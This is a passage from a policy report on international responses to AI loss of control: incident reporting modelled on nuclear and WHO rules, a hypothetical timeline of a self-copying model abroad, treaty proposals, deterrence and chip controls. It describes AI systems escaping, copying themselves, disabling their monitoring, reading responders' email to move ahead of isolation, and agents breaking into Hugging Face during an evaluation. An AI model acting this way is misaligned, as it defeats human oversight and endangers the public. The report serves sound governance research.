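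The levels were harmless in France, so a government could have argued that the release did not affect safety abroad and that it had no duty to report it. A vague reporting trigger makes this excuse easy. Other countries still knew about the release because air filters had caught it. An AI system on a foreign server leaves no such trace, so unless cloud companies and developers look for it, a government that stays silent may well keep it secret.

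### Disease outbreaks

The World Health Organization (WHO) runs a much more detailed system under its *International Health Regulations*, which cover every step from detection at a local clinic to an international alarm. The regulations are legally binding on 196 countries, and the latest text has applied to 182 of them since September 2025.

The trigger is a short decision procedure, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024). Countries must always report smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza and SARS, even if there is only one case. For anything else, officials ask four questions:

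- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. Countries must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government could notify WHO three days after a report reaches the capital and still be on time.

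The most useful feature of disease-reporting rules for AI may be the short list of diseases that countries must report even if there is only one case. A similar list for AI would avoid the problem with a scale that counts incidents, which can understate a single serious one. It might include a model running outside its developer's control, or an AI system that has disabled its own monitoring. For less clear cases, officials could ask whether the system can copy itself and whether other countries use the same model.

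WHO may also act on reports from other sources, such as journalists, doctors or other states, without waiting for the government concerned, and ask that government to confirm them. The government then has 24 hours to send a first reply and the information it has. If it turns down WHO's offer of help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. The 2024 amendments changed the wording of this rule from "may" to "should". Countries should also report a danger they find coming from abroad, for example when an infected traveller arrives. Under a similar rule for AI, a country whose cloud companies found a foreign model could raise the alarm even if the model's home country had not.

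COVID-19 severely tested these rules. ACEP Now's *WHO Panel Recommendations To Stop the Next Pandemic* recounts that Chinese doctors reported cases of an unusual pneumonia in December 2019, and that WHO picked up reports from Taiwan's disease control agency and others. WHO asked China about the outbreak on 1 January 2020 and received information on 3 January, later than the Regulations allow. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 January but did not recommend declaring an international emergency. WHO declared one eight days later.

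The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an expert group that reviewed these events, criticized both the rules and how they were used. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) quotes its co-chair Helen Clark, who said that the alert may have been fast by earlier standards, but "viruses move in minutes and hours, rather than in days and weeks". The panel's *Analysis of COVID-19 Chronology Points to Need for Urgent IHR reforms* adds that some of the duties were too imprecise. Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic* quotes the panel's complaint that step-by-step rules on confidentiality and confirmation slowed everything down. This complaint applies even more to AI, because software can copy itself faster than a virus can spread.

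Countries also have a reason not to report a loss of control. In November 2021, South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus, and dozens of governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa. A country that reported an escaped AI system might expect customers to abandon its AI companies. An agreement on reporting would work better if members promised not to punish the country that gave the warning.

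Because a promise to report does not create the ability to do so, the Regulations give countries five years to build the necessary capacity, with extensions if they need them. Outside teams evaluate that capacity, as they did in South Africa and Botswana in 2024. AI institutes could evaluate one another's governments in the same way.

### What exists for AI now

AI has no comparable system, although some of the parts exist. In November 2024, governments launched an international network of AI safety institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and the European Union. By July 2025, the institutes had run three joint tests, the last on AI agents. These exercises are mainly about method, with institutes running the same tests and finding out why their results differ. In December 2025, the network was renamed the International Network for Advanced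 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. As the name suggests, its members study and compare models, and they have no duty to warn one another of an incident.

Research on warnings and response is at an early stage too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out research priorities for AI safety, with chapters on monitoring the AI ecosystem and on incident response. A companion report covers managing the risks of agents. In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of five countries issued joint guidance on AI agents. This shows that close allies can agree on technical advice, but organisations are free to ignore it.

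The UN General Assembly has limited the UN's two new AI bodies to non-military AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss policy, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and publishes reports. It could help governments agree on definitions, but it does not keep staff on duty to handle emergencies.

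Reporting duties exist only in some places. Stix and colleagues note that California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control. The California law, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to send their reports to the state's emergency office. The EU code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet their duty under the EU's AI Act to report serious incidents. The deadlines differ widely from those for reactors and diseases.

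| System | Example of a trigger | Deadline | First recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear early notification | A release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | "Forthwith" | Affected states and the IAEA |
| International Health Regulations | One case of smallpox, or two of the four criteria | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |
| EU code of practice | Theft of a model's weights, or a model copying itself out | 5 days | EU AI Office |
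| California's Senate Bill 53 | Loss of control that causes death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | State emergency office, or an authority such as the police for imminent danger |

Under California's definition, an escaped or stolen model counts as a reportable incident only once someone has died or been injured, unless the harm qualifies on other grounds or the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a greatly increased risk of catastrophe. A copy running on a foreign server that has hurt no one might therefore not be reportable. Neither California nor the EU requires the office that receives a report to pass it to governments on other continents.

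### A copied model abroad

Suppose governments had built the missing parts. The following timeline is an illustration, not a forecast. Of countries A, B and C, only A and B have practised the emergency procedure.

| Hour | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A developer in A finds in its logs that a very large file has left its network. A server in B now answers test questions in the same distinctive way as the developer's unreleased model. |
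| 1 | The developer tells A's incident office what it has seen, what the model can do and where the server is. It keeps the weights and training methods to itself. |
| 2 | The duty officer consults the common list. A model running outside its developer's control is on it, so A notifies B and the coordinating body immediately. |
| 3 | B's duty officer calls back on the number in the official directory, in case the message is a fake. |
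| 5 | The data centre's operator in B saves its records and repeats the test questions. The answers match, which confirms the incident. |
| 7 | The operator isolates the server under B's own law. Its records show that the file has also gone to a data centre in C. |
| 8 | B warns C, but nobody answers at C's contact point. |
| 12 | The coordinating body sends every member a list of signs to look for, and cloud companies begin to search. |
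| 24 | C replies. B asks A to lend it two engineers who know the model. |

The warning can go out at hour 7, even if nobody knows yet whether a thief copied the model or the model copied itself. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident already allows for this kind of uncertainty, since states report the "assumed or established" cause.

If the number of copies doubles every six hours, the first copy becomes 16 by hour 24, when C replies. A government that waited the full three days allowed under the health rules would face 4,096 copies. After five days, the EU deadline for stolen weights, there would be about a million. A shortage of suitable chips would slow the growth long before that, but the early hours would still matter most.

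The timeline is weakest at its start and end. The whole response depends on the developer noticing the problem at hour 0, and Somani and colleagues found that detection is one of the main gaps. After hour 24, members might have to isolate data centres in several countries at the same time to stop the system from moving between them. Such a coordinated shutdown requires agreements on authority and timing, which is much more than a warning requires.

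### Common designs and shared secrets

If every country used the same safety device, an AI system that found one flaw could defeat it everywhere. Suppose ten countries install disconnects, and any given design has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. If they all use one design, there is a 10% chance that all the disconnects fail and a 90% chance that none do. With ten unrelated designs, it is almost impossible for all of them to fail, but there is a 65% chance that at least one country's disconnects will.

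Using different designs is therefore better if nine countries with working designs can still stop the system, and worse if the system can survive in just one country. The calculation also assumes that the designs are equally good. Experts would probably scrutinize a common design more closely, but attackers would put more effort into breaking it too. The HAWK signature scheme is evidence for both sides, since its expert reviewers missed the attack but the weakness was found before anyone had deployed the scheme.

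A sensible compromise is to standardise what a device must achieve and leave the design to its manufacturers. Countries could all require that software cannot close an open breaker, but buy breakers that work in different ways. This is harder for robots, because their permits need a common format if they are to cross borders. Manufacturers could build robots that accept a permit only if it is signed under two schemes based on different mathematics. Each government could keep its own signing keys, so that one theft would not expose every country. The standard would also need a procedure for replacing a scheme that fails.

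Sharing information could also help adversaries. A report on a stolen model could show a rival how advanced the developer is, and a map of power stations with weak disconnects would be valuable to an enemy. But a useful warning can be short. In the timeline above, B learns the server's address, the test questions and a description of the model's abilities, but never sees the weights. Published standards give away less than they might seem to, because a well-designed lock stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as the key is secret. Records of compute and unrepaired weaknesses are more sensitive, and governments would probably share them only with allies.

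The health rules generally let WHO keep a country's report from other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found another listed reason to act. This confidentiality makes countries more willing to report, but it also contributed to the delay that the pandemic panel criticised. An AI agreement could release the signs of an escaped model to every member at once and keep the developer's name and methods confidential for longer.

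The escaped system might also read the warnings. If it had broken into the incident offices' email, it could identify which servers they had found and move elsewhere before anyone isolated those servers. The offices would need to set up, and practise using, a way to communicate that does not depend on the networks under attack, such as dedicated telephones and code words agreed in person.

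## The case for a treaty limiting AI development

Warnings and emergency procedures help only if people can still stop an AI system when the warning arrives, and supporters of a treaty limiting AI development doubt that this will always be possible. They argue that if some losses of control are irrecoverable, the only reliable protection is not to build the systems that could cause them. Such a system would threaten every country, wherever it was built, so they believe states would have to agree together not to build it.

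Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted an especially detailed version of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). They want to stop the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. They think developers are not on track to solve alignment before someone builds it. They note that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, while the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely.

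Scher and colleagues call resilience a noble aim but consider it insufficient. They share the concern that hardening may come too late or fail to protect against a new kind of weapon. They add that some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against.

They also reject waiting for clearer signs of danger, because nobody can reliably predict when a model in training will acquire a dangerous ability. Once such a model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones. A halt in one country would achieve little. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into a US pause. If the US and China paused together without global enforcement, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

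### The MIRI agreement

Article I commits each party not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing so. Article II defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test a model against that definition, so under the same article anyone who exceeds the agreement's limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

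Article III gives most of the power to an Executive Council, whose first two members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, so each has a veto. A technical body runs the agreement daily, and in an emergency its director can change the limits for 30 days without the council's approval. A companion text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, instead has a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members, and most decisions need only a majority. The two-member council suits the countries whose consent matters most, but every other country would have to accept rules it cannot vote on.

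Article IV limits training runs by their total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a computer performs. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before training it.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site, and developers may use only techniques on an agreed list |
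| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban, with the same possible exceptions |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues want a margin because developers keep learning to do more with the same compute. Existing models could stay in use, including the 50 to 100 that had exceeded the ceiling by mid-2025. Some of these have open weights, which nobody can withdraw now that they have been released.

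Article V would require that, within 120 days, every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, be in a facility that its government has declared and inspectors can monitor. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. The chip limit also supports the training limits. Running efficiently, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours.

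Under Articles VI and VII, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility and check what it does there. If they couldn't tell, the operator would have to switch it off. Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow large-scale training outside monitored facilities, or improve AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Articles IX and X cover ways to detect violations, such as interviews with researchers and inspections at short notice.

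Countries outside the agreement would find it hard to obtain AI hardware, because members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines that make them. Non-members could still rent monitored chips over the internet, but members could withdraw that access too. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice under Article XV and hand over or disable its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment before its departure. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for such a condition. They acknowledge that North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

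Article XI requires a government accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The council can then order extra monitoring, demand the surrender of hardware or call for sanctions. Article XII allows a member to sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre if there is credible evidence that any state, member or not, is breaking the limits to develop superintelligence. Such "Protective Actions" must be proportionate and a last resort, and the other members promise not to retaliate. The treaty therefore uses sabotage to enforce an agreement, whereas some authors would use it as a substitute for one.

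Articles XIII and XIV provide for a review conference every three years and for tests of new models to see whether the limits need tightening. The agreement has no end date, and Scher and colleagues expect it may have to last for decades, until alignment researchers have had years of success.

They acknowledge that the political will for this does not exist, so they sketch a path that begins with much smaller steps:

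1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and sharing information.
2. They set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
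5. Countries use the time to work on alignment and other problems, and to build joint resilience measures for critical infrastructure.
6. They develop superintelligence safely.

The first two stages closely resemble an incident channel and shared monitoring, so a government could support them without deciding whether to back a treaty. The next stage is a much larger step, because the government would go from telling a rival about a training run to giving the rival's inspectors the power to forbid it.

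### Restrictions that depend on risk

A fixed ceiling stops harmless models along with dangerous ones. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional treaty that would stop a project only if auditors found it too dangerous. The trigger is again training compute, but the paper leaves the threshold to the national AI safety institutes. The earlier proposals it reviews suggest thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

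Safety institutes or other public bodies would test any model above the threshold at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private firms could audit the developer's security and risk management. The institutes would need to be convinced that the model posed no unacceptable risk, including loss of control. If they concluded that the risk was unacceptable, the treaty's member states would have to ensure that development paused.

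The proposal does not specify what happens if auditors are unconvinced that a model is safe but cannot conclude that it is dangerous. That could easily be the usual outcome, because Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe evaluation as an immature science. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe, and the researcher Luca Righetti's point that a model able to answer questions about biology can't necessarily help a novice make a weapon. By Scher and colleagues' reasoning, a pause after a failed audit may also come too late, because the dangerous model already exists.

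Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, follow the model of the UN climate convention. States would first sign a general treaty with shared aims and procedures, and then negotiate protocols on particular problems. The paper, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, lists nine possible protocols, on subjects such as sharing the economic benefits of AI and its military use. The first priority would be a protocol on public safety, with restrictions that depend on a system's estimated risk of global catastrophe:

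- **Negligible:** no common restrictions.
- **Manageable:** developers and users need a licence that meets global standards.
- **Tolerable:** only a joint international laboratory may develop and run the system.
- **Unacceptable:** nobody may develop it until better safety measures exist.

The joint laboratory would remove the competition that tempts companies and countries to cut corners. Scholefield and colleagues, by contrast, would subject even an international laboratory to their audits.

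Under the convention, politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would estimate the risk each system posed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe core damage below one in 10,000 a year. They admit that methods for estimating AI risk are at an early stage, and they advise regulators to use the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. If regulators followed that advice and set a limit as strict as the nuclear one, many of the most advanced systems might count as unacceptable, because some experts' estimates of the danger are so high. The convention could then be almost as restrictive as the MIRI agreement.

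### Amodei's ladder

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a milder version of the argument. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must slow how fast their models improve so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. He does not call for a halt. But he warned that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of rogue AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet, in a worse version of that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*.

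ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes his plan. Leading companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with offices, badges and laptops. With help from the US and other democratic governments, the companies would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democracies would then seek agreements with authoritarian governments, and Amodei ranks these from the easiest to the hardest:

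1. a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons
2. tests of models before release, perhaps through a global standards body
3. a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves
4. full pacing, which would slow the development of the most advanced AI in general

The easiest agreements would do the least to prevent loss of control. A ban on making biological weapons restrains people who misuse AI, and testing a model before release does not help if it escapes from its developer's servers during training. Only the speed limit and full pacing would slow the development of systems that might escape human control.

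Amodei thinks each side would lose little strategic advantage under the speed limit. He compares it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because a small hidden lead in self-improving AI might keep growing, while a few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between the superpowers.

Amodei's rivals quickly endorsed the call. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should slow down and promised outside evaluators the same access. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI supplies Anthropic with data-centre capacity, wrote "Dario is right". According to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious and the White House pushed back. The head of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, argued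 for running "as fast as you can" (Slashdot, *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development*, 2026).

These endorsements committed the companies to little beyond access for evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with proposed principles for legislation and some voluntary steps. In one of these steps, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares this to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he should stop. Häggström assumes six further generations of models, over which the waiting periods would add up to 12 weeks. Amodei presents the step as a small first experiment.

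Other critics worry about who would set the limits. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI developer Cohere, objected that a few firms would write the rules for everyone, a concern reflected in the title of Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports concerns that a slowdown would entrench the largest companies just as others are trying to catch up.

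Gomez's objection applies most strongly to standards that leading companies would agree among themselves, because those companies could choose rules that are expensive for newcomers to meet. It applies less to a ceiling like MIRI's, which would hold back the leaders and let smaller firms advance up to the limit. But two governments would write the rules under MIRI's agreement, so other countries could make much the same complaint.

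### Existing and proposed law

When Cass-Beggs and colleagues made their proposal, the only binding international treaty devoted to AI was the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which countries outside Europe can also join. It aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI, and it sets duties on matters such as transparency, privacy and discrimination. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that each country can decide how to apply it to the private sector.

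The convention excludes national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It also generally excludes research on systems not yet available for use. It may therefore not cover an unreleased model in a company's laboratory or a military programme, although a loss of control might well begin there. The convention sets no limit on compute or capabilities.

In the United States, the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

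### Better algorithms and hidden projects

A limit on compute becomes weaker as developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in five years would achieve what takes about 2.4 × 10²⁶ today, and within two and a half years a single chip could do the work of 16 today. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which may not be feasible and which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable. Efficiency can also improve suddenly, as it did when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold.

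This is why the agreement restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But a completely different approach to AI might need only a handful of people with ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement would not hold if such an approach succeeded.

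A treaty signed now would probably have to supervise the use of existing models as well as training, because AI systems that do research could speed up AI development. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could bring superintelligence much closer. Anthropic's waiting period, however, makes sense only if its models can help to improve their successors. Scher and colleagues expected supervising use to be more intrusive and harder to verify than supervising training.

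Covert projects are a danger even if the treaty sets the right limits. Scher and colleagues argue that the largest data centres are hard to hide and that large secret ones probably did not exist when they wrote. But governments may build them if negotiations take too long. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

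A government could also break the agreement openly, by expelling the inspectors and using its declared chips for prohibited AI development. Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them might delay such an attempt by a decade or more, but it would also end the use of today's AI. Scher and colleagues instead propose keeping the chips and relying on monitoring and the threat of enforcement. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

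### The price of delay and the power to enforce

A long halt could delay treatments that could save many lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement gives up benefits, but reply that people could keep using today's models and developers could keep working on specialised systems for medicine and science.

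Whether a halt would do more good than harm depends heavily on the assumptions, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that more advanced AI would prevent 20 million deaths a year, about a third of the world's total, and that a halt delays it by 20 years. The delay then leads to 400 million deaths. If AI has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people and the halt reduces this to 5%, the halt saves the same number of lives on average. With a smaller reduction in risk, the halt would do more harm than good. It would do far more good than harm if the calculation included the future generations that extinction would prevent, or if specialised AI brought large benefits in the meantime. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt that it would be long enough.

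A treaty's enforcement powers could also do harm. Article XII forbids using Protective Actions as a pretext for annexing territory, changing a regime or taking resources. A state that uses force must publicly explain its target and the conditions for stopping, and the council reviews the action afterwards. However, Article II presumes that a country training a large model without permission is trying to build superintelligence, even if the model is for its hospitals, which would make an attack easier to justify. Because the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block any finding that its own attack was unjustified.

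One objection to a treaty is that its surveillance and central control would encourage authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That fear is reasonable, but it assumes that the company has solved alignment, which Scher and colleagues consider unlikely.

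The consensus rule also weakens enforcement against the two countries that matter most. Either could veto an inspection of its own sites or a council call for sanctions against itself. If one cheated, the other could still impose its own sanctions, asset restrictions or visa bans. But if those failed, the last resort under the agreement would be to sabotage or attack the data centres of a nuclear power.

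## The case for deterrence and a technological lead

Sabotage is the last resort in MIRI's treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage could restrain governments without such an agreement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was running the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025. They expect that if a state bid aggressively for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without inviting its own destruction.

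The US government favours a different course, in which the leading country stays ahead and sets the terms. Neither approach needs a broad treaty, but the two are hard to combine because Hendrycks and colleagues expect superpowers to attack a rival that gets too far ahead.

### Mutual sabotage

A government that learns a rival is about to build superintelligence has two reasons to stop the project. The rival might lose control of the superintelligence, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate every other country. MAIM could therefore work even among leaders who disagree about how likely a loss of control is.

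Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. They think a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards would probably end in a loss of control.

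Hendrycks and colleagues reject two other ways of dealing with this danger. They consider a voluntary moratorium implausible because armed forces want the abilities, such as hacking, that would trigger the moratorium, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They also oppose a US "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because China could see the site by satellite and would not wait for the United States either to dominate China or to lose control of the AI.

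Hendrycks and colleagues are confident in deterrence because they think sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it, and a rival could attack during construction. They conclude that the AI superpowers are already in a standoff of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and only need to recognise it.

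Gruetzemacher's escalation ladder sets out steps against an AI system, while the one in *Superintelligence Strategy* sets out steps against another government's project:

1. **Espionage:** spying on developers' messages, staff devices and facilities.
2. **Covert sabotage:** stealing model weights, secretly degrading training runs or making chips fail more often.
3. **Overt cyberattack:** deleting code, or openly disrupting data centres and the power plants that supply them.
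4. **Physical attack:** striking a data centre or its power plant.
5. **Broader hostilities:** attacking many data centres, or threatening assets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states could usually avoid physical attacks, and they want governments to develop better cyberattacks for that reason.

They expect that keeping the standoff stable will take work. Each side must understand the escalation ladder and know that the other is prepared to climb it, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They propose that states build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that both superpowers remained vulnerable. Governments would also need to distinguish a destabilising project from a data centre that runs chatbots. The threat of sabotage would give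 them leverage to demand inspections, and in time they might install joint off-switches.

Several of these conditions require cooperation, so MAIM still depends partly on agreement. It replaces a treaty among many countries with narrower understandings between rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues intend the standoff to last only until states develop better ways to check on one another.

Deterrence also works only on governments that have something to lose. Terrorists may not care whether anyone sabotages their data centre, so Hendrycks and colleagues would keep advanced chips away from them, treating the chips much like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that identifies the chips and the buyer. Officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm the disposal of chips reported as broken or obsolete. New firmware could let a chip estimate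 its location from signal delays and disable itself in an unauthorised country.

### Thresholds, intelligence and accidents

Nuclear deterrence has an obvious line, since everyone can recognise a nuclear explosion, but it is much harder to say when an AI project becomes destabilising. Models already help to build their successors, and no single day would mark the change to fully autonomous research. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining thresholds, signalling intent and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems of deterrence, meaning open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP may be too strict or too crude, but a government would at least know whether it had crossed it.

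Covert sabotage is also hard to recognize, because training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage for the attacker, but a government that mistakes sabotage for a software fault won't be deterred from trying again. It might also mistake a real fault for sabotage and retaliate against a country that did nothing. Announcing the ladder in advance makes the general threat credible, but a government still wouldn't know why a particular run failed.

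The faster an AI project advances, the more its rivals need good intelligence about it. If recursive self-improvement makes progress ten times faster than normal, and a rival takes three months to detect it and decide what to do, the project will have gained two and a half years of ordinary progress. The rival must also choose a method of sabotage that makes the system safer, since corrupting a model's weights might make it useless or leave it capable and harder to control.

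Threatening rival governments also does little to prevent an accident in a country's own laboratory. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation, nobody was seeking strategic dominance, and a foreign intelligence agency would have had no obvious reason to sabotage the evaluation beforehand.

Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer. In their account, states would sabotage a project that risked a loss of control as well as one that threatened their power, so a reckless developer would have to expect an attack. They also call for extensive monitoring and control whenever AI systems automate AI research. The threat of sabotage addresses projects that are visibly dangerous from abroad, but not failures that the developer itself doesn't foresee. An attack on the original data centre would also come too late if the system had already copied itself elsewhere. Monitoring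 and controlling automated research is domestic safety policy, which a country would need with or without MAIM.

### Keeping the lead

The best safety argument for a national lead is that a country well ahead of its rivals can stop to fix a dangerous model without being overtaken, whereas a country level with them may feel forced to continue. A lead also gives a government bargaining power. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China, and said that the American lead was why Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

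US officials have more often cited national power. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*).

President Trump has also cited the lead as a reason to avoid regulation. In May he postponed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*. In September he agreed with President Xi Jinping to set up an alert system for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should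 stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

These statements weaken the argument from time. A lead makes the world safer only if the leader is willing to give some of it up, and the president treated the lead as a reason not to. However, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, the administration at first treated AI as a race primarily with China but later introduced restrictions, such as a June memorandum against using advanced AI for unlawful surveillance of US citizens.

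### Chip export controls

The main tool for keeping the lead is control over chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, and it still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips there. Hendrycks and colleagues emphasise keeping chips from terrorists and small hostile states, but US policy also aims to slow China's progress in AI.

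China could still rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, issued a rule to close this gap. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that companies should not be able to get around the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

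According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is the processing power of about 760 H100s. Separate licence requirements apply to advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because US officials fear that buyers there might divert them. Customers with a US parent company are largely exempt from these requirements. The rule also formally withdrew a Biden-era regulation that would have controlled exports of some model weights but was never enforced.

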